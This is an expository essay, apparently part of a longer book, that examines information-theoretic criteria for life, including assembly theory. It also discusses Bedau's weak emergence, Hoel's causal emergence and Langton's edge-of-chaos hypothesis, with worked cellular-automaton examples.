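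The amount of information in a genome depends on the environment. *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes a lung disease, has lost at least half of its ancestors' genome. It lives in soft tissues that supply many of the substances its ancestors had to make, so genes that were information for those ancestors became entropy for the bacterium. Adami reports that about 89% of the remaining genome is information, but only with respect to those tissues.

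Processes other than selection can also make a population uniform. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that Adami's measure may also pick up local patterns of mutation. Suppose that mutation turns C into T much more often than the reverse, so that a useless position settles at 90% T and 10% C. Its entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the formula gives it 1.53 bits of information, although the position encodes nothing. Salt crystals are a more extreme case. Sodium and chlorine alternate in every one, so the formula gives each position the maximum score, although the energy of the bonds causes the pattern. Adami can exclude crystals because his method assumes a population shaped by mutation and selection, but the formula alone does not exclude them.

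The measure gives the mule a high score, since it inherits well-tested sequences from a horse and a donkey. But it also gives the disk and a bacterium that died a minute ago the same score as the living bacterium. Adami's information depends on the type of sequence and its history, so a particular copy has it whether or not anything is alive.

### Information that helps its holder survive

One way to separate the bacterium from the disk is to look at what the information does for each. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system needs about its environment to keep existing. They identify it by a thought experiment that a researcher can carry out on a model.

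1. Draw a boundary between the system and its environment, and choose a period of time, such as a year for a bird.
2. Choose a measure of how far the system still exists, called its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of its entropy, because an organism can live in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements that its atoms could take.
3. Start a large number of systems in their usual environments and record the viability at the end of the period.
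4. Start again with the same systems and environments, but pair them at random, so that the mutual information between them falls to zero. Change nothing else, and record the viability again.
5. Subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the value of the information.
6. Repeat step 4, but blur only some of the differences between environments. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability where it was in step 3.

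Some birds hide food and remember where. If someone moved each bird to a random forest, many would starve within the year, so the information in their memories has high value. Rocks swapped between fields would crumble no faster. A hurricane would also persist anywhere with a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere, even though, unlike a rock, it needs a constant flow of energy.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. It knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food that is one location away, so it doesn't need to distinguish locations 2, 3 and 4. It only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or within reach. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and an entropy of about 1.37 bits. The remaining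 0.95 bits are accurate but don't help the agent get food. Later studies found the same kind of surplus in richer models. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe a simulated forager whose food sensors could tolerate some noise before its expected lifetime began to fall.

The number of bits a system has does not show whether it uses them well. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it has semantic information of negative value. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove that a simple controller needs information about disturbances to succeed when they are unpredictable and require different responses. They also prove that two controllers with identical information profiles can have opposite results. For example, a thermostat with crossed wires has as much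 information about the temperature as a working one, but fails to control it.

A harder problem is who decides what counts as survival. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner remembers where its charger is. Scrambling its map lowers its viability if viability means having a charged battery, but not if it means staying in one piece, because a robot with a flat battery is still intact. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. They reply that, unlike an arbitrary goal, it has to make sense for any physical system, and that researchers may one day derive it from the system's own dynamics. A cell's own workings come closer to determining what counts as its survival, because a cell falls apart when it stops working.

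The range of environments matters as much. If every environment in the test has fuel, a flame, like a hurricane, has no information about its surroundings. If half of them have no fuel, lit flames occur only in the other half, and pairing flames with environments at random would put many of them out. Under the test, flames would then have information about fuel. This seems to me the weakest point of the definition, because the hurricane is excluded only if the environments are chosen sensibly.

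The mule easily meets the semantic criterion, because it uses what it knows to find food and water, and the criterion doesn't require it to breed. Bartlett and colleagues stress that semantic information belongs to individuals, whereas genetic information arises in populations. A virus particle outside a cell, like a rock, lasts about as long whichever host is nearby. But over several weeks, a population of viruses dies out among hosts whose cells it can't enter. The file on the disk has no semantic information. A curator might check it for errors and restore it, but the curator does the observing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. The robot vacuum cleaner is a good reason to doubt that it is enough.

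### Information that directs matter

Walker and Davies (2012), in *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, describe DNA as a passive store. Like a computer file, it affects nothing until something reads it. The genes a cell uses depend on the state of the rest of the cell, and what a protein does depends on the molecules around it. The information that matters is therefore spread through the whole system. Walker and Davies propose that life began when such information came to control the matter that carried it. This control runs from the whole to its parts, as when mechanical stress on a cell changes the activity of its genes. Walker and Davies leave open whether information is a cause in its own right or only a convenient way to describe what molecules do.

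Walker and Davies's main test for life is how a thing replicates. A trivial replicator relies on the physics and chemistry around it and can produce only a narrow range of things. A non-trivial one has a general builder that follows stored instructions, as in von Neumann's design. The closest equivalent in a cell is the ribosome, which can build any chain of the twenty standard amino acids, given the right instructions. Walker and Davies class crystals, viruses and computer viruses as trivial. They also think that early organisms made only of RNA would not have counted as alive, even if they evolved, because the same molecule would have stored the instructions and carried them out.

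To make the distinction exact, they use the length of the shortest program that could specify the replicator. A crystal needs only a description of one unit and an instruction to repeat it, while a non-trivial replicator has no description much shorter than itself. This test works for crystals but not for viruses. A virus's genome isn't a simple repeating pattern, yet the virus is trivial because it relies on its host's ribosomes, and compressibility doesn't measure that reliance.

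It is also unclear how to detect the change in control. Walker and Davies cite a toy model in which collective behaviour appeared each time the main flow of information switched from "parts to whole" to "whole to parts". The flow was measured by transfer entropy, which is how much one variable's present state helps to predict another's next state, beyond what can be predicted from the second variable's own state. But LuValle and colleagues warn that prediction and causation do not always coincide, and Walker and Davies concede that the model leaves out the feature they care about most, information that changes the rules. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) treats their account as an important forerunner, but finds no formal object in it that a researcher could use to identify which structures hold the controlling information.

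The account classifies the clear cases correctly. The crystal and the flame have no stored instructions, the disk's instructions control nothing, and every cell of the mule has the required machinery.

### Symbols and the machinery that reads them

*The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee, 2001) explains in more detail what it takes for stored information to control anything. It starts from Karl Pearson's 1892 question of how anyone can tell living things from lifeless ones if the motion of particles describes both. Pattee answers that this motion alone doesn't distinguish them.

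A gene can serve as a memory because its possible sequences have the same energy, so physical law doesn't favour one over another. For the same reason, physical law doesn't give any of them a meaning. For a sequence to have a meaning, some structure has to respond differently to different sequences. Pattee calls such a structure a constraint, and examples include switches, latches and enzymes. It must be flexible, since a completely rigid structure couldn't vary its response. The machinery that copies and translates genes works the same way on every sequence, and the differences between sequences first take effect when the finished protein folds into a shape that can do a particular job.

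Pattee uses an argument from von Neumann to show that physical law does not supply the distinction between symbol and matter. To predict what a system will do, a physicist has to measure its starting state with a device. The device is also made of particles, so the physicist could describe it and the system together under the same laws. But measuring the starting state of this larger system requires another device, and the combined description contains only particles in motion, none of which count as measuring anything. Similarly, if a biologist describes genes, enzymes and proteins as one collection of molecules, the description may be complete, but nothing in it counts as control. Pattee calls the division between a symbol and what it stands for the "epistemic cut". People must make this division to talk about symbols at all, but he denies that it splits the world into two kinds of substance.

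This argument applies equally to a thermostat or a door latch, so it can't distinguish life from machinery. Pattee's next condition, a loop he calls semantic closure, better distinguishes the two. The enzymes and RNA that read a cell's genes are themselves products of genes that earlier enzymes and RNA read. This loop explains why a single protein has no function outside a whole self-replicating cell. *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness* (Pattee, 2015) therefore traces the distinction between subject and object back to the first self-replication.

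Each of the mule's cells has this closure. A virus has symbols but relies on a host to read them. The disk also holds symbols, but they describe a bacterium rather than the disk drive, which engineers built. Pattee thinks computers encourage the belief that symbols are independent of physics, because their switches work so reliably that users can forget about them. He criticises Langton's automata and similar programs as "physics-free" models that miss what he considers the essential problem of how symbols control physical processes.

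### Counting construction steps

Semantic closure would be hard to look for on another planet. Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin, Walker and others developed, starts from something an instrument can measure. The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already made can be reused. The string ABABABAB takes three steps: join A to B, join two copies of AB, and join two copies of ABAB. A string of eight different letters takes seven. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds.

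The number of copies matters too, because one complicated molecule could be an accident. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, give the total for a collection of N objects as

A = Σᵢ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N,

where aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object and nᵢ is the number of copies. An object with only one copy adds nothing. The theory's central conjecture is that objects with a high index occur in large numbers only where something has selected them, which in practice means life or its technology.

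Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, tested this on molecules. In their model of random assembly, molecules with an index between 15 and 20 had about one chance in 10²³ of forming. They used a mass spectrometer, which breaks up molecules and weighs the fragments. Across more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks in the results had a correlation of 0.89 with the index, so they could estimate the index of an unknown molecule without working out its structure. Among samples that included bacteria, beer, minerals, coal and a meteorite, only those from living things scored above about 15. Some Scottish whisky scored lower, so a low score doesn't rule out life. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, have since trained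 a machine-learning model to estimate the index from simpler measurements of the kind missions to Titan and Europa could make.

Minerals complicate the threshold. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* reports calculated indices of up to 21 for molecule-like units in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite, that form without life. Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required to Determine The Threshold*, insist that measurements must determine the threshold. According to *The Physics of Causation* (2026), the threshold depends on the size of the system and the sensitivity of the instrument, with a limit of about 13 for non-living molecules in small laboratory samples and an expected 16 for much larger amounts of material. A value of 21 is well above both, and *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) lists the measurement of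 solids such as minerals as an open problem. For now, a score above 15 is better treated as strong evidence of life than as proof.

Other critics say the index is not new. File-compression programs of the Lempel–Ziv family also look for repeated pieces and store each one only once. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) places the assembly index in this family. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.874 between the index and one such program, LZW. *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (2022) reports that measures based on algorithmic complexity classify molecules better.

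Kempes and colleagues reply with examples of two strings that have the same assembly index but compress differently, and of two that compress by the same amount but have different indices. They also prove that finding the index is NP-complete, which means no fast method is known, whereas LZW is fast. Their best argument is that a short description does not make a polymer likely to form by chance. A short program can print the first 100 digits of the number e, so a polymer that spelled out those digits would have a short description. But without a computer to run the program, the polymer would be about as hard to form as any random polymer of the same length, and the assembly index reflects this.

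The reply shows that the index and ordinary compression are different quantities, but not that the index is better at sorting living samples from non-living ones, since two different quantities can do that equally well. Only testing both on the same samples can show whether the index is better, and the mineral results are a reason to include more non-living samples.

Even a perfect threshold would identify only the products of life, which need not be alive. The anticancer drug Taxol scores high even in a bottle, and Marshall and colleagues detected biological molecules in material about 14 million years old. They say they are looking for what life does rather than defining what it is.

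### What software could satisfy

The table applies each sense to the five cases. Walker and Davies themselves classify crystals and viruses, but most of the other entries extend a definition to a case its source doesn't discuss.

| Sense of information | Crystal | Flame | Virus | Mule | Genome on a disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between sequence and environment | Excluded by assumption | No sequence | High | High | High |
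| Use in survival | Almost none | Little, if fuel is everywhere | Depends on the timescale | High | None |
| Control of matter | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symbols with their own reader | No | No | Only in a host | Yes | No |
| Construction steps and copies | Usually low | Low | High | High | High if there are many copies |

The conditions based on control and symbols classify the clear cases best. This is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because Walker, Davies and Pattee all derived these conditions from present-day cells, and a mule is made of such cells.

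Software can meet some of these conditions without being able to perish. Adami's formula works for an alphabet of any size, including the instructions of a programming language, so a population of evolving programs can accumulate information in his sense. Some variants have to die out for this to happen, but a surviving sequence keeps its score even when it is only stored. Assembly theory would also give a high value to many copies of a complicated program, though this would mainly be evidence that programmers exist. Walker and Davies allow for life in non-organic materials, and their list of life's hallmarks includes neither metabolism nor death, but it does include a mixture of analogue and digital processing, which a purely digital program would lack.

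Pattee's closure is much harder for software to achieve, because a program doesn't build the processor that reads it. Von Neumann's automaton constructs its own reader out of cells on a grid, but it runs on a computer made in a factory. A robot that manufactured its own processors from stored plans would come closer to closure.

Only Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense of information requires a system that can perish, because scrambling the information must be able to change how well the system survives. They note that much of their approach works for any dynamical system, which would include a simulated one. Their food-seeking agent is a program, and it "dies" by entering a state it has almost no chance of leaving. The simulated agent has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the amount is zero if the system is the computer that runs it, because the chips last just as long whether or not the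 agent finds food. A program could pass the physical version of the test if its information helped keep it in existence, for instance by letting it detect a failing disk and copy itself to another in time.

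## Emergence and the independence of higher-level behaviour

Artificial life programs often behave in ways that nobody wrote into them. Reynolds's program has no line about flocks, and Conway's rule contains nothing about gliders. Scientists call such behaviour emergent, a word they also use for tornadoes, ecosystems and minds. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) identifies two hallmarks that these cases share. Underlying processes make up and generate the phenomenon, yet it is somehow autonomous from them.

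The two hallmarks of emergence seem to conflict. If moving molecules of air and water produce everything a tornado does, it is hard to see how the tornado could be independent of them. If the tornado has something extra, that seems to come from nowhere. An account of emergence therefore has to explain how a phenomenon can depend on its parts in one sense and be independent of them in another. "Autonomous" here describes a level of behaviour, not a system that determines its own states, persistence and aims.

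### Strong emergence

One answer is that wholes have causal powers of their own. Bedau takes his example of this view from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. For O'Connor, a property of a complex object is emergent if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot change unless something about the parts changes.
- None of the parts has it.
- It is something more than the parts having certain properties in a certain arrangement.
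- It directly influences how the parts behave.

Philosophers call the influence of a whole on its parts downward causation. This version is strong because nobody could work out the influence, even in principle, by adding up what the parts do to one another.

Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible, but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". By definition, a strongly emergent power can't come from combining the powers of the parts, so it would simply appear once the parts came together in the right way. He also objects that scientists make no use of the idea. When he wrote, its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them about 25 years old. This lack of evidence is a stronger objection than the resemblance to magic, since physicists accept some basic forces without deriving them from anything deeper.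 Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, agrees that people should accept strong emergence if good enough evidence turned up, and leaves open whether consciousness is a case of it.

Strong emergence is impossible in a cellular automaton. The rule fixes each cell's next state from the cells around it, so a pattern with an irreducible power over its cells would have to make some cell break the rule. A pattern can still affect single cells in an ordinary way. Bedau describes a glider gun that fires every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path turns on when a glider arrives, stays on for four steps and then stays off for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, but its effect is just the sum of what neighbouring cells do to one another over time. The causation isn't circular, because the gun affects later states of the cell and not the conditions that produced the gun.

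### Weak emergence

Bedau's own proposal accepts that the parts produce everything. It looks for the independence in what it takes to work out the large-scale behaviour. The 1997 definition has four ingredients:

- The system, S, consists of small-scale parts, whose number and identity may change. The states of these parts are its microstates.
- The microdynamic, D, is the rule by which the microstates change over time.
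- The external conditions are whatever else settles what happens. In a closed system without chance events, this is only the starting state. Otherwise it includes everything that enters or leaves the system and the outcome of every chance event.
- The macrostate, P, is a large-scale property that consists entirely of microstates.

Bedau calls a system's large-scale state P weakly emergent exactly when one can derive P from the system's external conditions and D, the rules governing its parts, but only by simulation. Simulation here means applying D to the starting state, applying it again to the result, and continuing until P appears or fails to appear.

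In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) illustrates the last clause with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The formula x(t) = A cos ωt gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time t, where A is the size of the swing and ω its rate, so nobody has to work through the swings in between. No such formula is known for the ball in a pinball machine, so anyone who wants its position has to play the game or simulate it.

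Bedau's main example is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that looks roughly like the letter R. It begins like this:

```
start        step 1       step 2
. . . .      . . . .      . . # .
. . # #      . # # #      . # # .
. # # .      . # . .      # . . #
. . # .      . # # .      . # # .
```

Over the first four steps, the number of live cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and then 8. After 100 steps there are five square blocks, a blinker, a glider and some unstable clusters. After 150 steps there are three blocks and two gliders, and the clusters are still changing.

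The R-pentomino does not grow for ever, but people had to run the pattern to find this out, because nobody knows how to work it out from the five starting cells and the rule. Growing for ever here means that the number of live cells eventually passes any limit. A glider gun does this because each new glider adds five live cells, and the R-pentomino would too if it never stopped producing gliders. Instead, it settles down after 1,103 steps. The debris left behind fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells and either never changes or blinks, while the escaped gliders travel on without multiplying. In the terms of the definition, S is the grid, D is Conway's rule, the external condition is the five-cell start, and P is the fact that growth stops.

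Simulation alone can't establish what happens at all later steps. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, cites the philosopher Alan Baker's reading of Bedau, on which to simulate is to repeat the microdynamic step by step. Any run covers only finitely many steps, so someone has to look at the pattern at step 1,103, recognise the blocks, blinkers and departing gliders, and show by ordinary proof that each will carry on as before. A defender of Bedau's definition can reply that the run is still indispensable, because without it nobody would know which patterns to reason about.

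### The world or our ignorance

Bedau insists that weak emergence depends on whether a shortcut exists, which is a mathematical fact, and not on what people know. If a new Newton discovered a shortcut for the R-pentomino, people would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent. Bedau also imagines an infallible calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Its answer might seem instantaneous to us, but it would still have to go through the steps.

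The drawback of this objectivity is that people can rarely be sure of a particular case. Bedau knows of no proof that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut, and relies on nobody having found a shortcut so far. He also cites a theorem that, because the Game of Life can run a universal computer, no single procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But this leaves open that a shortcut exists for any given pattern.

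Berenstain reports a deeper objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson. If a weakly emergent state reduces completely to the states of the parts, the need to simulate the system may show only that the state is hard to work out, not that anything at the higher level is independent of the parts.

Bedau accepts this for some cases but not others. He compares two streams of six evenly spaced gliders, one emitted by chance from an irregular heap of debris and the other by a glider gun. The histories of the individual cells fully explain the heap's stream, and any independence is only a matter of what people can follow. The gun's stream has a further explanation. Any other gun of the same kind would have produced the same stream, whichever cells it consisted of, and if something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have fired more. Similarly, a transit strike that puts too many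 cars on the road makes everyone late for work, whichever cars they are.

This seems the best argument for the independence of higher-level behaviour, but it depends on how robust a pattern is, not on how hard it is to derive. A more robust pattern can even be easier to derive. Once someone has followed a gun through one 46-step cycle, they can use simple arithmetic to work out where its gliders will be after a trillion steps. The more regular a large-scale pattern is, the better it can be explained in its own terms, and the less of it anyone needs to simulate.

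### Dull facts and random ones

Bedau's definition also covers many facts that few people would call emergent, such as whether an arbitrary cell is live at step 900 of the R-pentomino's history. Bedau accepts such cases and agrees that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules. He says that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception", and that scientists have to pick out the cases worth studying.

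Berenstain objects that the definition includes large-scale states with no pattern, as long as nobody can derive them without simulation. Berenstain proposes adding that a weakly emergent state must be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell's state. This would rule out a truly random grid, which, unlike a chequerboard, has no such description.

This excludes less than it seems to. Bedau describes a variant of Conway's game in which a cell is live at the next step if and only if exactly two of its neighbours are live now. Almost any starting pattern grows into a spreading mess that looks random. In one of his runs, 30 live cells inside a 10-by-10 square grow for 50 steps, by which time the mess could cover an area of up to 110 by 110 cells. Yet the starting square, the rule and the number 50 are enough to reproduce it exactly, so the mess is highly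 compressible if every description counts. Excluding it would take a further restriction, such as a ban on descriptions that work by simulation. Bedau would not want it excluded, because the way the mess spreads from nearly any starting pattern is one of his examples of a robust large-scale law.

Another way to handle dull facts is to say that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda, whose proposal Tabatabaei Ghomi discusses, measures how emergent a fact is by the amount of simulation needed to derive it. Bedau also accepts degrees of emergence. But as Hovda acknowledges, the amount depends on how someone describes the system and what they count as a step. A program that updates every cell and one that moves each glider as a unit would give different totals for the same pattern. Facts that need more computation also aren't necessarily more interesting. The state of one cell after a million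 steps of some messy pattern could easily count as more emergent than the fate of the R-pentomino.

### Irreducible but predictable

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to compute its outcome than to run it. Bedau equates this property with weak emergence.

Suppose one bacterium divides, its offspring divide, and none die. Finding the total after n generations by adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Doubling the total each generation takes only n steps, and some ways of computing 2ⁿ take roughly log n steps. Counting one at a time is therefore reducible. An irreducible process would have no such shortcut.

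Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only by standards that no scientist needs to meet. The theorem about universal computers excludes a single method that works in every case, but not a set of methods that work in most. Comparisons of running time hold in the long run but can fail over shorter periods. Approximation can also make prediction easier. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied one-dimensional automata, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. They found that merging neighbouring cells into larger ones can turn an irreducible automaton into one whose behaviour is easy to predict.

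This creates a dilemma for anyone who bases emergence on irreducibility. If prediction has to be perfect, every natural system is unpredictable and so everything is emergent. If good predictions are enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that emergent behaviour is unpredictable. In 2008, Bedau specified that simulation is the only way to reach an accurate and complete derivation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this makes this idea of emergence trivial, because nobody derives the state of any real system with complete accuracy.

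That criticism is fair for pinball and the weather, but weaker for programs. Anyone can predict a blinker perfectly for ever, but apparently nobody can predict the R-pentomino perfectly without running it, so even the strictest standard separates some cellular automata cases from others. Bedau also never held that weakly emergent behaviour is unpredictable in every respect. In another variant of Conway's game, both birth and survival require exactly three live neighbours, and Bedau's experiments suggest that every start soon collapses into a few still or blinking remnants. An observer who knows this can predict the collapse, but has to run the game to find out which remnants will be left. Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument therefore refutes the inference from "irreducible" to "unpredictable", but leaves weak emergence standing as a narrower claim about exact derivation.

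### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a theory of causal emergence. They compared how strongly causes determine effects at different levels of a system, and claimed that a coarse description can carry more causal information than a fine one. Their original measure was effective information, which Hoel (2025) explains in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. To calculate it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and computes the mutual information between the imposed state and the next state.

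Here is a system with four states. Each row gives the chances of what comes next.

```
           to 1   to 2   to 3   to 4
from 1     1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 2     1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 3     1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 4      0      0      0      1
```

If the experimenter starts equally often from each state, all four next states are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty after states 1, 2 and 3, and none after state 4. The average is about 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

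States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped as A, and state 4 called B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If an experimenter imposes A and B equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits for the detailed description. Specifying which of the first three states the system is in only adds noise.

The main objection is that the coarse version changes how often the system starts in each state. The system starts in one of the first three states three quarters of the time in the detailed version, but starts in A, which groups those states, only half of the time in the coarse version. If the experimenter keeps the original frequencies, the system starts in A in three quarters of the trials and in B in one quarter, and the result is 0.81 bits again, so the entire gain came from the new frequencies. In general, grouping states can never increase mutual information while the frequencies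 stay fixed.

Hoel replies that each level should have its own experiment. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that count as it. His revised theory also no longer requires equal frequencies. One of its scores is the effective information divided by log₂ n, the maximum for a system with n states. The four-state description scores 0.81/2, or about 0.41, and the two-state description scores 1. With the original frequencies, the two-state description still scores 0.81.

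So the gain remains, but in this last comparison it comes from dividing the same 0.81 bits by a smaller maximum. Hoel could add that causes become more reliable, since state 2 leads to state 3 only one time in three, whereas A always leads to A. But a group is also easier to predict than one of its members. The example does not establish Hoel's claim that coarse descriptions can offer more than convenient compression. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) describes causal emergence as a compression of causal structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, had made a similar complaint about an earlier essay of Hoel's, in which he found hardly anything that the most orthodox reductionist would reject.

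*Causal Emergence* (2022) raises another problem, which is that interventions on Hoel's large-scale variables are ambiguous. "Put the system into A" could mean putting it into state 1, 2 or 3. The choice makes no difference here because the three states behave identically. But if grouped states behaved differently, the effect would depend on which one the experimenter picked.

The original theory selected a single best level. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) score every possible grouping and keep those that score higher than all the finer groupings they contain. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight states in 4,140. In the example above, joining any two of the first three states raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and joining all three raises it to 1. Joining state 1 with state 4 lowers it to about 0.05. Five of the 15 groupings are therefore kept: the original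 four separate states, the three that join two of the first three states, and the division into A and B.

Jansma and Hoel's largest examples have only 40 states, and their method assumes the researcher already knows every transition probability. They also count coarse descriptions that don't match how the fine description behaves over time, and report that excluding these made no significant difference. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats a coarse description as usable only if the match is close.

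Causal emergence and weak emergence can occur separately. The four-state system shows causal emergence, but we can tell without a simulation that it will stay in A if it starts there. Conversely, Hoel notes that there is no causal emergence when every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. A reversible cellular automaton can meet this condition and still have behaviour that is very hard to compute in advance.

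### Unprogrammed behaviour and autonomy

An artificial life system can behave in ways that nobody programmed without acting on its own account. No programmer wrote the number 1,103 into Conway's rule, but the R-pentomino has no aims and does nothing to keep itself going. A high score for causal emergence doesn't show that a system acts on its own account either, because the four-state system reaches the maximum just by staying in whichever group it starts in. Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom and autonomy require psychology to add to the causal workings of the brain and body, but even if they are right, that would be one requirement among others.

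A model by the physicist Norman Packard, which Bedau also discusses, is stronger evidence for the inference. Simple agents search a grid for resources, reproduce if they find enough, and pass on genes that link what they sense to what they do. In one version, each agent also has a gene for its own mutation rate. Under natural selection, mutation rates fell until most lay between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. In earlier runs, the best-adapted populations had mutation rates near this range. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled all the genes for behaviour. Mutation rates rose while the population evolved new ways to find resources, and then fell again, although nobody had programmed this response.

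Bedau calls these agents autonomous because each one's behaviour depends only on its own strategy and surroundings. That gives them some control over their own states, which the R-pentomino lacks. Their ability to adapt is weakly emergent, but the programmers decided what the agents need to survive, how fast it is replenished and which traits can mutate, and the agents can't change any of this.

Behaviour can be both predictable and autonomous. A bacterium that reliably swims towards sugar is easy to predict, but it is still acting autonomously because it is feeding itself.

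## Whether complex computation needs a balance of order and chaos

Conway's rule, which can support a universal computer, falls between two of Bedau's variants, one whose patterns soon collapse and one whose patterns spread into a random-looking mess. In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, Langton (1990) hypothesised more generally that the capacity for complex computation is most likely to appear near a transition between ordered and chaotic behaviour. Unlike most of his proposals about life, this hypothesis makes predictions that people can check on a computer.

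### Sorting rules by one number

There are far too many cellular automata to examine one by one, so Langton looked for a number that would put them in a useful order. He picked one cell state as the resting state and defined λ (lambda) as the fraction of entries in a rule's table that lead to any other state. If a cell can be in K states and its next state depends on N cells, itself included, the table has K^N entries. If n of these lead to the resting state, then

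λ = (K^N − n) / K^N.

Suppose each cell in a row takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. The table for this rule is:

```
cell and neighbours   000  001  010  011  100  101  110  111
next state             0    0    0    1    0    1    1    1
```

With 0 as the resting state, four of the eight entries lead to 1, so λ = 0.5. In Conway's table, 140 of the 512 entries lead to a live cell, so λ is about 0.27.

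λ is 0 when every entry leads to rest. It is 1 − 1/K when all the states appear equally often, which is as mixed as a table can be. In a two-state automaton, swapping the names of 0 and 1 turns λ into 1 − λ and leaves the behaviour the same, so values above 0.5 mirror those below it.

Langton sampled rules in two ways. In one, he filled each table from scratch by tossing a biased coin for every entry. In the other, he started with a table that led almost entirely to rest and replaced a few entries at a time, so that he could follow one table as λ rose. The second method gave this sequence on a ring of 128 cells, with four states and five-cell neighbourhoods:

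| λ | Typical behaviour | Steps to settle into it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All cells at rest | About 2 |
| 0.20 | Rest, or small repeating patterns | 7 to 10 |
| 0.40 | Repeating patterns with longer periods | About 60 |
| 0.45 | Moving structures, rather like gliders | Almost 1,000 |
| 0.50 | Repeating patterns, after a very long delay | About 12,000 |
| 0.65 | Chaos | About 10 |
| 0.75 | Apparent randomness | 1 |

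The settling time grew roughly exponentially with the number of cells in the ring at λ = 0.5, but did not depend on the number of cells near either end of λ's range.

Wolfram had already sorted automata into four classes by how they behave from random starts:

- **Class 1:** almost every start leads to the same uniform state.
- **Class 2:** almost every start leads to a fixed pattern or a short cycle, and different starts can lead to different ones.
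- **Class 3:** almost every start leads to chaos, meaning behaviour that looks unpredictable.
- **Class 4:** some starts produce complicated local structures, which may last a long time.

Langton's sequence runs through these classes in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, which puts class 4, the complicated class, between order and chaos. Wolfram suspected that every class 4 rule can support a universal computer. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) object in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* that nobody can verify this, because class 4 has no precise definition.

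### Why computation might need the middle

A computer has to store information, move it, and let stored and moving information change each other. In a strongly ordered automaton, a change to one cell soon dies out or stays where it is, so cells can store information but cannot send it far. In a chaotic one, the effects of different changes spread quickly and mix until the original signal cannot be recovered. The Game of Life avoids both problems because its blinkers can store information and its gliders can carry it.

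Langton looked for signs of this trade-off in about 10,000 runs of two-dimensional automata with eight states. He measured the mutual information between a cell's state and its state one step later. On average, it was close to zero below the transition, jumped at it, and then declined slowly as λ rose further. He reasoned that cells need some correlation to have a common code for signalling, but that with too much they only copy one another. He also conjectured that life began near such a transition, and that organisms evolved more and more control over the conditions that keep them there.

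These measurements concern conditions that computation may require, but they don't show that any of the sampled rules computed anything. Researchers would need a task with right and wrong answers to test that.

### Packard's experiment

Packard had set such a task in 1988. A row of cells starts with a random mixture of 0s and 1s. If it contains more 1s than 0s, the rule should turn the whole row to 1s, and otherwise to 0s. This is difficult because the answer depends on the whole row, but each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. Having each cell adopt the majority state around it isn't enough. Under the three-cell majority rule, for example, any two adjacent cells in the same state keep each other as they are, so the row usually freezes into stripes.

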